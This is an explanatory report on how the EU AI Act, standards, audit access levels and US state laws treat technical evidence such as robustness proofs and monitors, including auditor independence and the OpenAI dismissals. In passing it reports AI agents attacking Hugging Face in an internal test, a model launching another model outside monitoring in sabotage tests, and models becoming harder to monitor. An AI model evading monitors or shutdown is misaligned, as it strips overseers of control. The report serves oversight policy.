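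Numerical limits such as 10⁻⁹ depend most on experience. Regulators could derive that figure because they had counted both accidents and flight hours. There is no comparable count for general-purpose models, and no agreed unit of use, which could be a conversation, a task or an hour of an agent's work. To base a limit on experience, a regulator would first need reports of harmful incidents and figures on how much people use the models.

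## How far would a certificate or monitor satisfy the EU AI Act?

Like other European product safety laws, the EU AI Act requires the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to show that the system meets the legal requirements before selling it. The strictest requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, apply to high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These articles neither require nor rule out a formal or statistical certificate.

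A system can be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives exam scoring, sorting job applications and remote biometric identification as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a surgical robot.

These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements so that harmonised standards could be ready first (Mondaq, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Systems already in service by then come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities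 have a separate deadline. A provider that sells a system to private customers in November 2027 and leaves its design alone may therefore never have to produce the evidence.

SMIRK and the collision-avoidance networks would also largely fall outside these requirements, because the Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own safety laws. Those laws are to incorporate comparable requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, while medical devices, toys and radio equipment remain directly under the Act.

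### An invented tunnel camera

Suppose a company sells a camera system for road tunnels. A neural network labels each image "clear", "stopped vehicle" or "person on the road", and the system closes the tunnel if it detects a stopped vehicle or a person. The system is high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component in the management of road traffic.

The company has run a verifier on 10,000 test images and proved that 87% of them keep their label when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 (two brightness steps). The system also has a monitor, an out-of-distribution detector that alerts the control room.

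The company would file the proof in its technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists what this must contain, including:

- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and an explanation of why they suit this system
- test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible
- the system's limitations, its foreseeable unintended outcomes and the measures for human oversight
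- the harmonised standards the provider applied, or a description of what it did instead
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

Annex IV does not require the details an auditor needs for a formal proof, such as the verifier's version or the arithmetic the proof assumes. But it requires all test reports, so an assessor can argue that the company has to include the images on which the verifier failed or ran out of time.

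Article 43 determines who examines this file before sale.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Biometric system, provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards, or with only part of them | A notified body |
| Other high-risk uses, such as exams, hiring and road traffic | The provider |
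| Safety component of a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The tunnel company would therefore assess its own proof. Annex VI requires it to check its quality management, compare its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirm that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Authorities can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to see it before the first tunnel opens. Under Annex VII, a notified body would examine the quality management and the documentation, and carry out its own tests if the company's tests did not satisfy it.

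Autischer and colleagues found that a self-assessment can miss problems if it relies on documents. Their system reads emotions from faces for an interactive film, a use the Act classes as high-risk. They assessed it with a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The data for the first version included too little information about people's race and age to test for fairness, and technical tests revealed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation. Their improved version met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the questionnaire's six dimensions. They conclude that such a questionnaire is good preparation but cannot replace harmonised standards.

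### After the tunnel opens

A monitor helps with more of the Act's duties than a proof does, because several of them concern the system in operation.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise dangerous situations and follow the system's performance, and the provider must keep any records under its control for at least six months. The tunnel's monitor could log every alarm with the image and the operator's response. The company could not tell from this log how many people the system missed without raising an alarm, so it would still have to stage such cases.

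Under Article 14, people overseeing the system while it runs must be able to notice anomalies, avoid trusting the output too readily, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. The monitor helps them notice anomalies. To show that operators can respond in time, the company needs data from real shifts, including the number of false alarms.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Such data might show that alarms doubled after a tunnel's operator replaced the lamps. The provider would then know that the images had changed and could test whether the network still recognises people under the new light.

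The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Any retraining, however, voids a formal proof. If the company retrains the network every month and describes this in its original documentation, it may never need a second conformity assessment, but it would need a new proof each month. In the same documentation, it could commit to rerunning the verifier after every retraining and withdrawing the new version if fewer than 85% of images pass.

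A monitor can also create new duties for the company. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat supervising another system as a safety function. A monitor that is itself an AI system, like the tunnel's, could therefore be a high-risk safety component. The company would then have to show that the monitor is accurate and robust too.

### One standard for ten subjects

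If a harmonised standard described a sufficient robustness test, the tunnel company could follow it and rely on the presumption of conformity. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards. The European Files lists ten subjects in the request, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The only standard with legal effect so far is EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard that CEN and CENELEC published in July. It is not specific to any sector, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers who implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this presumption to 14 October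 2026.

Article 17 requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reports. The tunnel company could follow EN 18286 to show that it has a procedure for deciding how to test robustness, but this would not show that 87% is enough.

| Subject | Article | European text | Presumption of conformity in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Yes |
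| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | No |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | prEN 18229-1 | No |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | No |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC took two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee that writes these drafts. CEN and CENELEC also allowed the delayed drafts to be published after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. Even after publication, a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

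The way CEN and CENELEC write these standards is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open, but cannot force it to comply (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The inquiry followed a complaint from a civil society organisation. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the organisation objected that the standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards, that they don't publish minutes of their meetings, and that the representation of interests is unbalanced.

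The complaint matters for technical evidence because a standard that allowed a system to miss one person in a thousand would decide how much danger the public has to accept. The people affected would want to know who argued for it. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman had also asked whether the Commission has the expertise to review the substance of the standards, and whether it would replace deficient ones with "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission adopts itself.

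### What ISO/IEC 24029 adds

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 already covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted as a European document, gives an overview of assessment methods. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call Part 1 highly generic. They expect Part 3 to add tests and metrics but doubt that one more document can be detailed enough for so many different uses.

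Part 2, from 2023, is a methodology for using formal methods to prove robustness. It distinguishes several properties a provider might want to establish:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same throughout a stated set of inputs.
- **Sensitivity:** the output varies by no more than a stated amount.
- **Relevance:** the output depends on the inputs that ought to matter.
- **Reachability:** a system that acts repeatedly can or cannot get into a stated set of situations.

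The tunnel company's proof is a stability proof for each of 8,700 small sets of images. Part 2 also describes the main families of proof methods and their uses at different stages of a system's life. The company could list Part 2 in its technical documentation as a standard it had followed, and it and an assessor would then have shared terms for discussing and questioning the proof. But Part 2 does not set the size of the pixel changes or the share of images that must pass. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited it.

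### Which sentence the 87% supports

The proof is most useful as evidence of meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, which calls for measures, where appropriate, against attacks specific to AI, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The company has shown that, for 8,700 images, no attacker can change the network's label by altering pixels within the limit. This is stronger evidence than a report that testers tried some attacks and failed.

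It has little practical value in a tunnel, though. An attacker would need access to the connection between the camera and the computer to alter every pixel by the right amount, and with that access could replace the whole image with a picture of an empty road. An attacker inside the tunnel would more likely cover the lens or wear something that confuses the network, and either would change some pixels by far more than two steps.

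The proof gives much less support for Article 15's requirement of resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Smoke, headlights and dirt on the lens all change the image by more than the proof allows. If vibration shifts the image sideways by one pixel, pixel values along the edge of a white line can change by a hundred steps.

The 87% also includes any images whose label is wrong but proven to stay the same. If the network labels 94% of the test images correctly, its verified robust accuracy lies between 81% and 87%. The images that matter most may also be among those without a proof. If 500 of the 10,000 images show a person on the road, the company could reach 87% without a proof for any of them.

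The proof does not address logging, human oversight or the quality of the training data. For the other requirements, part of the difficulty is the wording of the law.

### "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible"

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but gives no metric or threshold for it. Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can supply one without first specifying which aspect of performance has to remain stable and what kind of disturbance it has to withstand.

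Whether the system performs well enough depends on which mistakes do the most damage. In a video filter for children, blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop may accept false alarms in order to catch more thieves. A tunnel operator would probably accept some needless closures, but frequent ones cause traffic jams and tempt staff to switch the system off. The company's proof treats all three labels alike, so it doesn't reflect any of these choices.

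The disturbances differ just as much. Tamponi and colleagues mention that a system for medical scans may have to handle a different scanner, patient size or radiation dose, while a text classifier encounters typing errors and changes of style. For a tunnel, an assessor would want smoke and spray covered before pixel changes of 2/255. Proving anything about smoke requires a mathematical description of how smoke alters an image, which the company would have to develop and test.

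Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" is even harder to meet. A proof for 87% of images does not show that 90% was impossible, so the company would have to compare its network with alternatives. Training for stronger proofs can also make a network less accurate, as it did in VNN-COMP, and a tunnel network with proofs for more images but lower accuracy would not be more resilient in any useful sense.

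Article 8 makes the phrase easier to apply, because it requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 15 also allows robustness to come from redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The tunnel company could add a heat sensor that closes the tunnel independently of the camera. That would probably protect more people than raising the proved share from 87% to 90%. Aviation engineers use the same reasoning for runtime assurance.

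### "Acceptable" residual risk

Article 9 requires measures that reduce risk until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The sentence does not specify who makes this judgement. For the tunnel system, the company does, though an authority or a court may later disagree.

Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't set any. The company could declare before testing that at least 85% of images must keep their label, and its proof would then pass. But that threshold is a share of test images, and it is unclear how that share relates to injuries.

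A threshold for missed people would be more useful. Suppose the company installs the system in 50 tunnels, and 20 people a year enter each one on foot. If the system misses one person in 1,000, it will miss about one a year across all the tunnels. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence is expensive but feasible. The company needs about 3,000 staged cases without a miss, under conditions that represent real use.

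A statistical certificate could thus establish the expected number of misses, on stated assumptions, but not whether one a year is acceptable. To judge that, somebody has to compare it with what happens when staff watch the screens without the system, estimate how often a missed person is hit, and decide whether further protection is worth its cost, and a company with sales at stake has a financial interest in the answer.

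### Foreseeable misuse and fundamental rights

The risk assessment must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A tunnel operator might dismiss its night staff because the cameras seem reliable, or use the system on an open road. The proof covers neither case. The monitor could detect use on an open road, because the images would look unfamiliar, but it could not detect that the night staff were gone.

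A provider therefore needs to study users before it can specify anything for a verifier or monitor. It also needs to describe the intended purpose precisely. Mondaq reports that, under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a provider is taken to intend high-risk uses if it markets a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude them. So the operating domain in a certificate's proof or test should match the one in the provider's marketing.

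Fundamental rights are an unusual subject for product standards, which have mainly dealt with physical safety. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including them might appear to be a new challenge. It said it had asked CEN and CENELEC to make the standard-setting process inclusive and to gather expertise on these rights.

Tests and formal proofs can help answer some questions about rights. The tunnel company could test whether the network misses wheelchair users or children more often than other people. To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100 for each group with 95% confidence, it would need 299 staged cases per group without a miss. A bank could formally prove that its credit model never changes a decision when only the applicant's sex changes. Even with a correct proof, the model might still disadvantage women through related information, such as part-time work.

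Other rights, such as privacy, can't be measured by an error rate. A system can get better at detecting pedestrians and still record too much about the people who drive past its cameras. From December 2027, certain deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027. An assessment can include test results, but people still have to weigh them.

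### The whole lifecycle

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". But a tunnel changes after the proof or statistical test is complete. Lamps age, the operator repaints the walls, and new vehicles look different from those in the training images.

The monitor is the better evidence here, provided that the company checks the monitor as well. If the company retrains the detector on recent images, a slow deterioration could come to count as normal and no longer trigger alarms. Repeating a fixed set of staged tests every six months would reveal such a decline, and neither the proof nor the monitor's log can replace these tests.

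### Three ways to narrow the gap

Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would define shared principles and terms, and field-specific standards would name the relevant risks and suitable tests. A public repository would collect benchmarks, experience from supervised trials, and new methods that providers suggest. For a tunnel camera, a field-specific standard could list smoke, glare and vibration, so that a provider could no longer test only against the disturbances its network handles well.

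This proposal would remove much of the vagueness about what a system must withstand. It would not by itself determine how many failures are too many, although a standard for a single field could set that limit more sensibly than one for all AI. The main obstacle is capacity, since CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to publish the first standard requested of them, and this proposal would require many more. A repository that anyone can extend could grow faster, but somebody would have to reject bad methods.

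Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, start from the legal text instead. They divide its duties into eleven groups and assign each a list of things an assessor can do. Some are controls, which concern procedures and documents, and others are tests of how the system behaves. For robustness and safety they list seven:

- stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases
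- detection of changes in the data
- deliberate faults in a realistic environment
- spare components that take over after a failure
- attacks by testers
- handover to a human
- a check that the system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy

The tunnel's monitor would count towards the second and sixth items. A formal proof doesn't fit any of them, although Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their lists are complete. With the lists, an assessor would be less likely to forget a subject, and two assessments would be easier to compare. But the lists contain no pass marks, so two assessors could complete every item and still disagree about whether the system is robust enough. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, so an assessor could confirm that an operator can override the system without measuring how often operators notice its mistakes.

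The research literature offers little help in turning these duties into something a program can check. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, sorts 121 works by what they formalise. At the level of legal obligations, it found almost only regulations and background material, and hardly any methods. The survey covers only fact-checking, but a verifier in any field needs a specification more precise than "acceptable".

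Numerical thresholds are the most direct remedy. Because Article 9 already requires thresholds, a standard or an authority could supply them without a change in the law. Under Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal, for example, a public authority would set the acceptable failure rate. A limit on how often the tunnel camera misses people would work, because testers can stage the event and recognise a failure. A numerical threshold would work less well for software that ranks job applicants, because people disagree about which rankings are mistakes.

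### The case for open wording

Lawmakers had reasons to write "appropriate" instead of a number. The same article applies to tunnel cameras, exam scoring and border control, and no single failure rate suits them all. Numbers also become outdated. If the Act had fixed a size for pixel changes in 2024, providers would now be training networks to meet it whether or not such changes matter in use, and correcting it would require Parliament and the member states to agree on an amendment.

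A fixed number can also protect a careless provider. Suppose the law required 85% of images to keep their label at 2/255. The tunnel company could then claim to have done its duty even if it had never tested the system in smoke. Under the present wording, an authority can answer that a system that fails in smoke is not appropriately robust, whatever its score. Courts have long applied similar terms, such as "reasonable care", and gradually made them more definite by deciding particular cases.

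That defence depends on somebody questioning the provider's judgement. The tunnel company assesses itself, and an authority may not look at the file until after an accident. Without agreed tests, the authority would also struggle to compare the system with others. The arguments for open wording are therefore convincing for the Act itself, which must cover every use and is slow to change. They are much weaker for standards about a single use, where experts can name the disturbances, set a figure and revise it.

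### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk product, such as one that sorts job applications, the product still has to meet Articles 9 to 15. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

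Under the Code, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Safeguards must be robust to adversarial pressure, such as jailbreak attempts. The Code's examples of safeguards include input and output filters, ways to make chains of thought more transparent, and techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees. Both monitors and certificates would therefore count as evidence. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate, and signatories decide for themselves what level of risk to accept.

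The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter whose supporters include members of the European Parliament and researchers, three organisations object that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. Verifying claims about a monitor would mean staging harmful cases on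 the developer's current model and counting how often the monitor raises an alarm.

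## Who would check the evidence, and with what access?

Assessors cannot answer most questions about a certificate or a monitor unless the developer gives them access. How much access they need depends on what they are assessing.

To check a formal certificate, an assessor needs the network's weights, the specification in the exact form given to the verifier, and either the proof or a verifier to rerun. The weights are needed because the proof consists of calculations with them. A collision-avoidance network from ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights, which a company could send by email, but the weights of a leading language model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. Once assessors have the files, they depend very little on the developer's goodwill, because any two who run the same proof checker on the same files should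 get the same answer.

A statistical certificate requires only query access, where the assessor can send inputs and read the outputs. But the assessor has to control how the test inputs are sampled, because a developer could leave out the difficult ones, and almost any system would then pass. The assessor also needs enough queries. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,603 queries without a failure, which would take three months on an account limited to 50 a day. If the developer can recognise the assessor's account, it could also store the inputs and train the next version on them.

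To check a monitor, the assessor needs logs and live tests. The logs should show every alarm and how people responded, and the assessor should choose which days to read. The live tests are staged cases of misbehaviour, and they are much easier to run if the assessor can switch off other safeguards. Suppose a monitor reads the answers of a chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests. Testing for a 99% detection rate takes 299 harmful answers, so the assessor would have to send about 30,000 requests. With a version of the model that doesn't refuse, about 300 would be enough. The assessor should then repeat some tests on the product as customers receive it, because harmful answers from a model that usually refuses may look different from those of a model that never refuses.

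### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. A level indicates how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
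| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; written statements by the company | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; all safeguards removable; safety cases, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
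| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; any process, decision or member of staff | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring, or collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

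At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence. For example, they repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the same as the deployed one. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think countries such as the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

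They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Either of the two levels above AAL-2 could cost several million dollars a year.

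In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The table's dates for these two levels assume that significant investment starts soon. One missing capability is reliable compute accounting, a record of what all of a company's chips were doing, which would expose an undeclared training run. The record has to be very accurate. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 98% of their time, the missing 2% is enough to run 2,000 chips on an undeclared project all year. AAL-4, the top level, would also require auditors to destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and to use formally verified logging software so that their tools can be trusted.

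Protected computing environments, in which auditors could test a model without seeing its weights, are at an early stage. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in production.

### Which level each artefact needs

A statistical certificate for one fixed version of a model needs only the access that AAL-1 provides. Confirming that customers receive this version requires AAL-2.

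An AAL-1 auditor can also measure a monitor's detection rate, since this level includes access to the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch classifiers off. But an auditor needs AAL-2 to see records of how the company handled alarms and to interview the people who handled them. So an AAL-1 audit, the level recommended for frontier developers in general, could establish that a monitor raises alarms but not that anyone responds to them.

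A formal proof about a frontier model would require complete access to its weights, and therefore AAL-3. But the first such certificates will probably cover small components, such as a classifier that filters requests, and a company could hand over that component's weights without exposing the main model.

Even a correct certificate can mislead people about a company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor examines one part properly and readers take the result to describe the whole. The company may have other models with weaker safeguards, or may change a filter's threshold after the audit. These researchers therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems that only its employees use. The attack on Hugging Face supports their recommendation, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, which an audit of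 only OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

They also propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For certificates, the auditor would treat an unexplained gap in the log of verification runs as a probable failure.

### What BSI's new schemes examine

Companies can already buy some product assessments. In October 2026, for example, BSI launched assessments of finished language-model applications and of how a company manages a single product's risks.

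Nothing in Biometric Update's account of these schemes suggests that BSI checks formal proofs or measures how many staged attacks a monitor catches. Testing a finished application also tests any filter built into it, but only as part of the whole. If the application gives no harmful answers, the test doesn't show whether the filter blocked them or the model never produced any. No certification scheme appears to cover a proof or a monitor in its own right, so a developer with either would have to commission a specialist separately.

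### American laws on auditors and audits

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that, according to Mondaq, make California the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without being on it. Auditors may not take work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter being examined. Audit reports must include the scope, the results with supporting documents, the limitations and a signed statement, and auditors must keep the records for at least ten years.

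The law covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems an AI developer needs to comply with state law, so a mathematician who checks a robustness proof for a customer would probably not have to register.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by demonstrating expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing metrics and methods for doing so. Developers get a modest incentive to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning of this wording is unclear but that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. If so, courts will need to look at what the auditor examined, because otherwise a company gets the same benefit from an easy audit as from a thorough one.

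SB 813 also directs the state to avoid duplicate work by accepting reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq mentions ISO/IEC 42001 audits as a possible example, subject to a gap analysis. That analysis will be important for technical evidence, because an ISO/IEC 42001 audit might not measure a monitor's detection rate.

An executive order of 18 September brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the register opens.

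Illinois has the duty that California lacks. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

The federal government so far has only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no technical test, so an external auditor could meet its terms without measuring a failure rate or staging an attack on a monitor.

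Other federal plans were still under discussion that autumn. A bill called the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

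### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would make its voluntary arrangements compulsory. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page report (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026) after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

California, rather than AI companies, would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, says companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures and assess companies continuously. They would have sufficient access to the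 models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency.

CalMatters lists several further proposals that bear on who checks the evidence:

- The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or technical expertise.
- It would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their own.
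- Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

The shutdown demonstration is the most concrete technical requirement here. An assessor can watch the developer attempt it, time it and check that no copy is still running. But an announced demonstration with a cooperative model is weak evidence that the shutdown would work on a model that has gained access to the controls. In OpenAI's sabotage tests with Astra, the model once started another model outside the monitoring system. This suggests a harder shutdown test, in which testers could instruct a model to keep a copy of itself running in an isolated replica of the company's systems and see whether the shutdown still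 works.

The phrase "sufficient access" is less specific. If lawmakers took it to mean query access, the IVOs could check little besides statistical certificates. A law could avoid this by listing the access needed for each kind of claim, including access to the weights for any claim that rests on a proof.

The recommendations concern only catastrophic risks, which state law currently defines as single events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. A certificate for a hiring system or a tunnel camera would usually fall outside the scheme. The experts who helped write the report argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will find it easier to test for other harms later. That may be true of auditing institutions, but testing a model for bias in hiring requires different data and skills from testing whether it can help with a cyberattack.

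None of this was law by early December 2026. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. He also said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The decision therefore probably falls to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers.

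### Auditors who want to be invited back

In most current arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the terms and controls access. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the lawmaker behind AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators and asks what they avoid saying to keep their access.

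Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that she wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an institution that would both accredit and fund evaluators.

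The comparison fits statistical certificates best. A developer could commission three auditors who make different assumptions about typical inputs, and publish only the most favourable bound. It fits formal proofs less well, because anyone with the files can rerun the checker. But an auditor can still be too lenient by accepting a specification that leaves out the dangerous cases.

Financial auditing offers some protections, but they are hard to apply to an industry as small as frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that served only frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for audits. Auditors could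 take on other work, or the limit could be raised, but a higher limit would weaken the protection.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that making payment independent of the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their advice on payment is more credible because it goes against the most convenient business model for auditors.

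Having the state assign auditors, as California is considering, would address companies' shopping for lenient auditors more directly than disclosure rules would. The company would still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor with the next job. The state would need to know enough about each auditor's skills to assign the work sensibly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. A dispute in October 2026 showed how fragile that cooperation can be.

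OpenAI had let METR examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Shortly before the dispute, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors on the paper about monitoring chains of thought, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question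 the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter describes. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also wrote that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company.

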